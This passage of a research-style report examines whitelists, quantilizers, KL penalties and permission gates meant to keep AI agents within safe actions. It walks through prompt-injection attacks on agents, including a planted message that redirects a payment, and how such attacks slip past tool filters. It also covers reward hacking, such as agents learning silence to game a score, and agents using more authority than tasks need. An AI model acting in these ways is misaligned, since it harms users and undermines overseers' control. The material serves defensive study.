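where w is the probability that the agent first gives to the true model, and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one tenth, β must be 99.999% to guarantee a 99% chance. With β at 95%, the formula guarantees nothing. A long period in which the mentor makes the decisions can raise w before the agent starts to act.

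The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it, as they would if they were listing bad events to avoid. But the true model must be among those the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable for a powerful agent. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent this cautious would avoid a harmless event that has never happened before as readily as a disastrous one. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they have no bound on how long this takes.

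### When the agent searches among permitted actions

The agent may behave differently from its mentor even if every action it takes has a precedent. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Each choice of heads has many precedents, but an observer who watches for long enough will become sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin.

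The way an agent selects actions can weaken the evidence that a whitelist is safe. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 permitted ways of freeing disk space, and one of them destroys data. Choosing at random causes harm once in 1,000 times on average. But if the destructive option also frees the most space, an agent that looks for the most space will pick it every time. Engineers who tested random choices may have measured the 0.1% failure rate correctly, but that rate doesn't apply to this agent.

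Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes the method. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the agent's goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

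The bound on harm takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping only the top share q and scaling it up to a full distribution multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If every action has a cost of zero or more, multiplying by that cost and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

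A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as actions drawn from the trusted distribution, and one with q at 0.01 at most 100 times as much. If 3,000 trials from that distribution without a failure bound its failure rate at 0.1%, the bounds for these two quantilizers are 1% and 10%. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such bound. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better at the agent's goal than a quantilizer.

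Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much good the agent's score leaves out. Without that limit, the trusted person's behaviour might look acceptable on average only because large unmeasured benefits offset large unmeasured harms. The quantilizer could then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

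Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score for leaning forwards. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of demonstrations, which may explain part of the gap between theory and results.

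The bound also weakens quickly when the agent makes many decisions. Ten choices, each with q at 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to repeated decisions with an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the harms from different decisions are independent. That assumption would rule out cases where individually harmless steps are disastrous together.

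*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises more basic questions, such as where a trusted distribution comes from and how to choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The first question is pressing for a whitelist, because a list of permitted actions doesn't record how often a sensible person would take each one. The engineers would have to work out those frequencies from the administrators' past work.

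### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a related method, in which they first train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a score, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for the action and the imitator's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most common way to keep a learned score accurate during training, and notes that it also limits how much the policy can learn.

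The method protects strongly against actions the imitator would never take, because the penalty for giving them any probability is infinite. But the imitator is only a prediction of the trusted person, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the person never deletes backups, but the imitator, having seen limited data, gives deletion a 0.5% chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, even though the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

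They argue that new situations make this much worse. A careful imitator can't predict with certainty what the person would do in a situation it has never seen, so it has to leave some probability for actions the person would never take. An agent trying to increase its reward can seek those actions out. Strategies that get nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, so an imitator that favours simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule them out.

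Their theorem uses twins again, this time of models of the person. Every model of how the person behaves has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The twin fits everything observed before the event equally well and its description is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it meaningful probability. After the event, the agent can follow a nearly optimal policy with a total KL divergence from the imitator that depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward, and not on how safe the person was.

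Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst model it considers, so a twin model that the data has not ruled out prevents harm. An imitator averages over its models, so the twin only adds a small probability of bad behaviour, which an agent that relies on the imitator can amplify.

More training data hardly helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

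Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the agent, trained from another copy, played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words) had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of information). With 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about 1 in 22,000 conversations.

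The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence at the start used most of their divergence budget, and staying silent used almost none. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat agents more often, so a low average divergence per token was not reassuring. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

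Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to a student. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to the imitator but exceeded it relative to the people the imitator had learned from. The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to switch permanently to behaviour that the trusted source would almost never show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not the ideal reasoner in the theorem and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being a good strategy.

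Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator would keep several plausible models of the person and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the true model is among them, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the real person. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. This works much like a whitelist, since an action is forbidden if even one plausible model gives it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator, and they were reluctant to recommend approximating it with a handful of models when a mistake could be catastrophic.

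Other researchers have applied pessimism to the score instead of the imitator. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a scoring model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers remained reliable without a KL penalty, and the resulting policy did better than one trained with the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers in systems that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. This made the systems less likely to pick answers that exploited faults in the scoring, and moderate to high weights on caution kept most of the benefit of generating more answers. Both studies concern language models' answers, where the result of a bad choice is a poor reply. For an agent that deletes files, the score would need to be pessimistic about every destructive option the agent could find, including those that look familiar.

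## How precisely a permission is written

Engineers judge an action safe by examining particular cases of it, but the whitelist entry they write may cover many more. Suppose they tested restarting the web server at quiet times and wrote the entry "restart a service". That entry would also permit the agent to restart the customer database at noon.

How much an entry permits depends on what the gate checks. Each row in this table includes the checks from the rows above it and adds one.

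| What the gate checks | Entry for restarts | What the new check stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | Restart any service | Use of unlisted tools | The agent restarts the customer database at noon |
| Its arguments | Only the web server or the reporting service | Restarts of the database | The agent restarts the reporting service while it is converting customer data |
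| The current state | Only when no conversion is running | Restarts during a conversion | An attacker gets a line into the logs that tells the agent to restart the web server |
| Where the argument's value came from | Only a service that the monitoring system reports as failing | Restarts suggested by a planted log line | The agent restarts a failing service every minute, so it never stays up |
| Earlier actions | At most twice an hour | Constant restarts | Harmful combinations that nobody wrote a rule for |

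Each check needs information that the gate has to get from somewhere, and each can refuse legitimate work.

### Checking only the tool's name

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "send money", with arguments such as a recipient and an amount. The coarsest whitelist contains only the tools' names. AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that Ray also used, includes a defence of this kind called the tool filter. A language model reads the user's request and selects the tools the task seems to need, and the agent can use no others. The filter protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

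*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, repeating the whole set five times. Although the filter is a simple list, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.2% to 4.2%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 79.0% to 72.4%.

The filter cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill. The filter permits the payment tool because the task needs it. A planted message gives a different account number, and the agent sends the $100 to the attacker's account. The filter allows the payment because its list of permitted tools does not restrict the recipient.

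Of the 609 AgentDojo attacks that Li and colleagues used, 85 (14%) misused a tool the task already needed. The filter was noticeably weaker against these than against attacks that required another tool. The share of such attacks could be much higher in practice, because AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goals in advance, while an attacker who knew about the filter could choose goals achievable with the permitted tools.

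### Checking arguments and the current state

The obvious repair is to list the permitted recipients and cap the amount. This works for arguments with few acceptable values, but engineers often leave other arguments unrestricted. *Trident* (2026) describes a gate for agents whose next step depends on what they read. In one series of 909 AgentDojo attacks on the gate, one succeeded. The planted text included an instruction to visit a web page, and the whitelist allowed visits to any page without approval. Visiting a page lets the agent read it, but also sends a request to whoever runs the page.

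When a permission is broader than a task needs, an agent may use the extra authority even when nobody is attacking it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that narrow tools tend to require specific arguments, such as a folder or an account, while broad tools require few or none. The easiest call is therefore often the one with the most authority. In tests that Li and Zhao cite, agents kept to the authority a task needed in fewer than 15% of requests.

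A list of approved recipients also doesn't specify which of them should get the money. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a system that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Their banking policy permits payments to anyone the user has named or the user's account has paid before. In 288 attacked runs, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of them, however, the agent sent the attacker's requested payment to someone the user's account had paid before, which the policy allows.

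Some arguments are acceptable only in certain circumstances. An airline may forbid changes to its cheapest tickets, so the gate has to check a booking's fare class before allowing a change. The NOMOS gate collects such facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the agent to write that the customer has agreed.

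Yu and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent had the company's policy in its instructions throughout. In the airline tasks, 234 of the 353 changes it made without the gate (66.3%) broke the policy's encoded rules, compared with 3 of 116 (2.6%) with the gate. In the retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with the gate.

The agent made only a third as many changes in the airline tasks with the gate on, yet it completed 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate. With one attempt per task, that difference could be due to chance, as could the small drop in retail, from 52.4% to 50.2%. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own gate, FORGE, and three stronger models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. A forbidden change usually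 makes a τ²-bench task fail anyway, so a refusal with an explanation gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake. Refusals do more harm on tasks where the legitimate action looks like the attack.

### Checking where a value came from

In the bill example, the attacker's account number may be valid, but it is wrong because it came from a message unrelated to the bill. A gate can detect this if it records the source of each value.

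In ToolFence, a language model writes a rule for each argument of a tool call before the agent starts. The model is given only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. A rule can fix the argument to an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require it to come from a particular source such as the bill, or leave it free. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules. When Li and colleagues removed the argument checks in one set of tests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed, from 44.3% to 45.0%.

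They also measured what each level of detail contributes, using a set of proposed actions that included 285 unauthorised ones. A gate that checked only the tool's name admitted 254 of the 285, or 89%. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced the number admitted to 231. Adding a check that the action came at the right stage of the task reduced it to 118, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 5. The gate refused no legitimate proposals at any level.

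The last two checks look the most effective partly because Li and colleagues themselves added actions at the wrong stage and repeated uses of a permission when they built the collection. The experiment shows that each check catches violations the others miss, but not how common each kind of violation is in practice.

All five remaining failures came from one task, in which the user's own request lists the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord". The check passes because the account number comes from the user. Tracking the source of a value can't help when someone has deceived the user.

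Information can also pass through several steps before it does harm, as when the agent in the Tether example copied the inventory into its report. FORGE keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with links from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. One of its rules blocks an email to an outside address if the links lead back from the email to both untrusted text and sensitive data. When Palumbo and colleagues planted instructions to send out top-secret plans, an agent with only a written warning complied in all five runs. With FORGE, it sent nothing and still completed the legitimate task every time.

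AgentDojo gives a better idea of how much ordinary work a policy prevents. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with two policies on the tasks they had used for the tool filter. The stricter policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context. It let 1.0% of attacks succeed, counting only those that took effect, and the agent completed 32.2% of ordinary tasks. The more detailed policy checks whether the user asked for each action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It let 0.8% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 57.3% of ordinary tasks.

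More precise rules therefore let the software complete many more tasks without letting more attacks through. Still, it had completed 72.4% of tasks with the tool filter. Reducing the share of attacks that got through from 4.2% to 0.8% lowered task completion by another 15 percentage points, which is worthwhile for bank transfers but perhaps not for restaurant bookings.

Engineers also have to decide which sources to trust, and that can be hard. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, in which a language model writes rules from each user's request. If the user asks to pay a bill "like last month", the request contains no account number, so Progent's rule can't specify the recipient. Of the 16 banking attacks that got past Progent, 12 came from two tasks that involved paying a bill. NOMOS stopped all the payments to the attacker in those tasks, but in one of them it also refused the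 legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

A rule that treated the bill as trusted would allow that payment, but it would also accept an account number that an attacker had written into the bill. *Trident* proposes a solution for companies that keep records of their suppliers. An email may influence which supplier on file the agent pays, but the account number must come from the company's records, and the amount can't exceed a cap. At most, an attacker can then make the agent pay the wrong amount or the wrong supplier. Under this rule, the agent can't pay suppliers who aren't on file.

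### When permitted actions add up to harm

Suppose a company caps each payment at $5,000. An agent can stay under the cap and still spend $98,000 by making twenty payments of $4,900. Lowering the cap would block large legitimate payments and only make the agent split its spending into smaller ones, so the gate needs to keep a running total of what the agent spends.

Let T be the amount the agent has already spent today and B its daily budget. The gate permits a payment of x only if

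T + x ≤ B

and then adds x to T. With B at $10,000, it permits two payments of $4,900 and refuses the third. In terms of the earlier safety proof, T has become part of the state, and the gate can no longer work out which actions are safe without it.

The gate has to keep T correct. If T is $4,900 and two agents each propose a $4,900 payment at the same moment, both payments pass the check and T reaches $14,700. ToolFence, which limits the number of uses rather than dollars, prevents this by checking the limit and reserving a use in one indivisible step. According to Li and colleagues, a successful action spends the reserved use and a failed one returns it. If the gate can't determine whether the action happened, the use stays reserved until a person or another system does. The record also has to survive a crash, because a gate that restarts with T at zero lets the agent spend the full budget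 again.

Rules differ in how much memory they need. A spending cap needs one number, and Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file needs only a record of whether the agent has read it. FORGE's graph grows with every event because a later rule may depend on any earlier event.

Policies in *Trident* are finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as the agent acts. They can also store values from earlier actions, such as who sent an email, and compare later actions with them. One policy allows the agent to read a manager's email and reply to it, but forbids replying before reading. Before each task, software checks that the policy doesn't permit any action or sequence of actions that the organisation's broader policy forbids.

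A payment rule in the same system permits one payment of up to $5,000 and then expires. This caps the total without keeping a running sum, but a second legitimate payment needs approval.

The tests in *Trident* include 45 new tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to untrusted text. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and no defence, 68.1% of attacks succeeded. Trident reduced this to 4.1% when the experimenters granted every request for approval, and to zero if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. It also raised the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed from 20.2% to 54.2%. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, which had no attack, it lowered completion from 82.5% to 68.0%.

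Actions that don't involve money can also be acceptable individually but harmful in combination. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe an agent with permission to query a database and to update a project on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Either tool is acceptable alone, but the agent can use them together to copy customer records from the database into the project. They tested rules for such cases on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several. With all the rules in place, the gate judged every scenario correctly. Without the rules about combinations, it still judged all 12 single actions correctly but wrongly permitted 4 of the 8 sequences. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result shows what the rules do but not how many harmful combinations they would miss elsewhere.

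Nobody can list every harmful combination of actions, because even 50 listed actions form 2,500 ordered pairs, counting repeats, and more than 300 million sequences of five. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting the length of the sequence instead. Osogami argues that developers can recognise and exclude actions that are harmful alone, and that short combinations differ little from single actions, but that nobody can be sure thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has optimised them for a goal. In the simplest version of his rule, regulators may let agents take T actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very little risk.

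An advantage of the rule is that nobody needs to observe the state of the world to apply it. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, where it is more plausible that a few ordinary actions are harmless. A few actions are often enough to cause everyday harms, and the agent in the database example needs only two steps to leak the records. A limit on length can therefore supplement rules about particular combinations but can't replace them.

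### When the list itself is wrong

Organisations usually write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into rules that a gate can apply. Those rules may not match what the policy's writers intended. A person can often guess what a badly worded rule was for, but a gate applies it as written.

Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model makes mistakes in this translation. Of the 79 candidate rules it produced from the airline policy, 29 (37%) could not work as written, compared with 7 of 53 (13%) from the retail policy. The retail policy says to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

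The model's airline rules required the customer's confirmation for actions that only look something up, such as checking a flight's status. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

Software can find many of these defects by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools, but it can't determine whether a working rule has the right meaning. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should get them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

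These mistakes block legitimate work, so people would soon notice them, as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted for systems that refuse by default. Mistakes that allow too much are harder to notice. Some rules for AgentDojo banned an action if its "recipient" argument was unknown to the user, but the tools they applied to had no argument with that name, so the condition was never true and the ban never took effect.

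When Yu and colleagues repaired such a rule in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which are set in a workplace chat program, successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule rejects any target the user didn't name, and much of the legitimate work in those tasks involves people and links that the agent finds by reading.

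Mistakes like this are less dangerous if engineers phrase rules as conditions for permission. If the gate has no information about the recipient, it blocks the payment under the rule "Pay only if the user has named the recipient" but allows it under "Do not pay if the recipient is suspicious."

The translation can also leave clauses out. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail tasks, 21 involved two clauses for which the gate had no rule. Other clauses have more than one reasonable reading. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation, and Yu and colleagues took this to mean a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the share of violations without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%.

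An empty whitelist permits nothing under refusal by default, but other systems may treat it as no restriction. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes software that checks recordings of an agent's behaviour before a company releases a new version. If the whitelist of tools is empty, the software skips the whitelist check, so every tool passes unless a separate denylist forbids it. An engineer who deleted the last entry to forbid every tool would instead lift the restriction. The software also checks an argument against its list of permitted values only if the argument is present, so a call that omits the argument can pass unless another rule requires it. AgentTrustCI doesn't control a live agent, but a gate that did so with the same convention would allow actions the engineer meant to forbid. Moon and Varshney's checker failed in a similar way when it accepted the proof about an empty record.

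### Who states what the user wants

Li and Zhao make a general case for keeping permissions outside the model. If a model writes something defamatory, the harm is in the text, so training can teach the model to recognise and withhold such text. But whether an action is harmful can depend on who requested it. The same command to delete a user's account is routine if an administrator asked for it and harmful if an attacker planted the request. Li and Zhao write A for the authority the user has granted and auth(a) for the authority that action a uses. The action stays within its permission if auth(a) ⊆ A. They argue that A doesn't appear in the text the model sees, so training on that text can't teach the model to respect it.

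Li and Zhao cite tests of a model that developers had trained to reject prompt injections. When attackers disguised requests to delete accounts as quality checks, the trained model carried out 78% of them, while the original model refused. Trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of ordinary multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Li and Zhao conclude that the training had taught the models to react to suspicious wording, and that a gate holding A should make the decision.

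The claim that A is missing from the model's input is not always true. The agents in the τ²-bench experiments were given the full policy, and one still broke it in two thirds of its airline changes. This failure is a better argument for the gate than missing input, because it shows that a model may not follow a policy even when it can read it.

A gate can restrict software to trusted actions only if somebody has specified them, and Li and Zhao list this first among their open problems. In NOMOS, whoever wrote the organisation's policy has specified them. FORGE also needs its rules before the task begins, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't adapt them to an unexpected request. Their guarantee covers only the policy as written.

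ToolFence and Trident have a language model derive the permissions from the user's request, so they still rely partly on a model, which the gate was supposed to prevent. The model reads only trusted text at that point, so an attacker can't influence it directly, but it can misunderstand the request or fail to foresee a step. ToolFence therefore lets a second model approve missing permissions during the task. When Li and colleagues switched off this second model, the agent completed 35.8% of attacked tasks, compared with 44.3% with it on and 40.1% with no defence.

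The second model can also approve too much. Some attackers spread their instructions over several records, so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the user's task. ToolFence reduced the success rate of these long attacks from 76.3% to 29.4% with one agent model and from 82.1% to 38.3% with another. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to permissions that the reviewing model made too broad.

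A user who tells an agent to "do what Jane's email says" hasn't decided what to permit and has left the choice of action to the email. *Trident* concedes that no policy can therefore always tell the user's intention from an attacker's. On tasks of this kind, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the experimenters granted every request for approval.

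## Listed actions in conditions nobody checked

A whitelisted action can become dangerous later even if the whitelist matches the engineers' intentions exactly. The mix of situations the agent encounters may change, and may include some that never came up in testing. Or the same action in the same situation may start to have a different result. Both are kinds of distribution shift, but an action that remains safe under the first may be unsafe under the second.

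### New situations and changed responses

Suppose the agent used to restart services mostly at night and now does so mostly at noon. If the engineers proved restarts safe in every state of the environment model, the proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. The proof fails if a restart now does something the model leaves out, such as cutting off the payment system.

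In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) gave an early demonstration with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. A neural network learned to drive the cart in runs of 200 time steps. Bastani then used the network in runs of 1,000 steps, with the same physics.

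Before each step, the shield in this experiment checks the network's proposed action by simulating that action and then a backup controller taking over. It allows the action only if the backup could bring the cart, within 100 steps and without breaking the limit, to a state from which the backup can keep the pole up indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

In the 200-step runs, the cart was always safe with or without the shield. In the 1,000-step runs, the shielded cart was 100% safe, while the network alone had a safety probability of almost zero. Bastani defines safety probability as the chance that a randomly chosen moment of a run is safe. A network that was safe for its first 200 steps should score at least 20% on that measure, so the figure may instead be the chance that a whole run is safe.

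The shield depended on accurate sensors and on the equations of motion, which Bastani assumes engineers know exactly, but not on the conditions in which the network had trained. If somebody had fitted a heavier pole and kept the old equations, the shield could have predicted recoveries that the cart could not make.

Whether a change counts as a new situation or a changed response depends on what the model records. If the server's state includes a list of the programs that depend on each service, the gate can block a restart that would cut off payments because the situation is new. If the state has no such list, the situation looks the same but the restart has a new result. Engineers can deal with some changed responses by recording more facts, but they have to know which facts matter.

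### How far test results carry over

For an action that engineers approved after testing, the mix of situations does matter. Let r(s) be the probability that the action fails in situation s. Let P(s) be the share of tests that took place in s, and Q(s) the share of uses that do. The failure rate is the sum of P(s) r(s) over all situations in testing, and the sum of Q(s) r(s) in use. Suppose for now that r stays the same. Subtracting one from the other gives

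new rate − old rate = Σ (Q(s) − P(s)) r(s)

Since r(s) is between 0 and 1, the difference is largest when the action always fails in the situations that have become more common and never fails in the others. It then equals the total probability that has moved from some situations to others, which statisticians call the total variation distance, or TV. Therefore

new rate ≤ old rate + TV

Another bound uses ratios. If no situation is more than M times as common in use as it was in testing, then Q(s) ≤ M × P(s) for every s, and

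new rate ≤ M × old rate

This is the same arithmetic as the quantilizer's bound, with situations in place of actions.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 restarts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, or an average of one failure per 1,000 restarts. If the total variation distance between the tested and new conditions is 0.05, the bound rises to 5.1%, or 51 failures per 1,000. If instead no situation has become more than 10 times as common, the bound is 1%, or 10 per 1,000.

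Which bound is more useful depends on the change. Suppose the engineers ran half their tests by day and half at night, but the agent then works only at night. Half the probability has moved, so the first bound is 50.1%, which is too high to be useful. Night-time restarts have become twice as common, so the ratio bound is 0.2%. If the agent meets a situation that never came up in testing, the ratio is infinite and only the first bound applies.

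These worst cases can happen. If restarts always fail during database conversions and never at other times, and 0.1% of the tests took place during a conversion, the failure rate in testing is 0.1%. If 5.1% of restarts in use take place during conversions, the failure rate rises to 5.1%, the maximum under the first bound.

To use either bound, engineers need a reasonable estimate of Q. They can log the hour and the server's workload at each restart, but a distance calculated from those logs misses any difference the logs don't record. The agent also affects Q by choosing when to act. If it finds that a restart clears an error message, it may begin to restart services mainly when they already have problems.

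Some situations lie on a scale, such as how full a disk is. For these, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use a bound that takes account of how far the situations have moved:

new risk ≤ old risk + ρ × L

Here ρ is the smallest average distance that conditions must move to turn the old distribution into the new one, and L is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. The result is about a predictor's errors, but the same reasoning works for an action's failures. If every restart happens with the disk 5 GB fuller than in testing, and each gigabyte adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk, a rate of 0.1% rises to at most 0.2%. Total variation can be close to 1 here, because it treats 50 GB and 55 GB as completely different. The bound is no help if restarts always work at 99 GB and always fail at 100 GB, because L is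 then very large.

All three bounds assume that the action behaves as before. Gokavarapu and colleagues use a counterexample to show what can happen when it doesn't. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always 0, and a predictor that always answers 0 has a risk of 0. The inputs then move by an arbitrarily small distance, and the correct answer becomes 1 everywhere. The predictor is now always wrong, so its risk is 1. The change in the correct answers causes the entire increase, which would be the same if the inputs hadn't moved.

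The same can happen on the server. The agent restarts the same services at the same hours under the same workload, but every restart now interrupts payments. The total variation distance between the logged situations is 0 and the largest ratio is 1, yet the failure rate has gone from at most 0.1% to 100%. If c is the average increase in r(s) over the situations in use, the first bound becomes

new rate ≤ old rate + TV + c

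Engineers can estimate the distance by watching when the agent acts. To estimate c, they have to see what the action does under the new conditions or have some other reason to think it works as before. Gokavarapu and colleagues make a similar point about predictors. Without an assumption about the correct answers, the bound needs an extra term that nobody can work out from the new inputs alone.

### Ariane 5

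The Ariane 5 rocket had no whitelist, but its engineers approved software based on a precondition that later stopped being true. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course on its first flight and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board chaired by Lions traced the loss to software kept from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of the software aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence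 and didn't need the feature. The developers kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer. A 16-bit integer can't be larger than 32,767, so converting a larger value causes an error. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. To keep the computer's workload under 80%, they protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

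On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed within its limit because the rocket couldn't gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to exceed it. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit, and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later because it was running identical software. The backup was useful only if a random breakdown stopped one unit and left the other working.

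The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The alignment software was safe to run in flight only if the horizontal bias fitted into 16 bits. Nothing in the software checked this, and the board found nothing in the source code that directly justified leaving the variable unprotected. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on it. In 1992, the engineers dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Lions accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite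 risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

The software reacted to a given speed as it always had, but it faced new situations because Ariane 5's normal path led to speeds that Ariane 4 never reached in the same period of flight. The total variation distance between the two rockets' speed distributions was close to 1, so Ariane 4's successful flights put no useful limit on Ariane 5's failure rate.

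Lions recommended that the engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check those assumptions against the restrictions on using the equipment. The board also wanted no software function to run in flight unless the rocket needed it. The equivalent for a whitelist is to remove unused entries, since somebody must keep checking the preconditions of every entry that remains. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency said it would follow all the recommendations, including switching off the alignment function after lift-off and testing the unit on real trajectories.

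### Live data in the scratch folder

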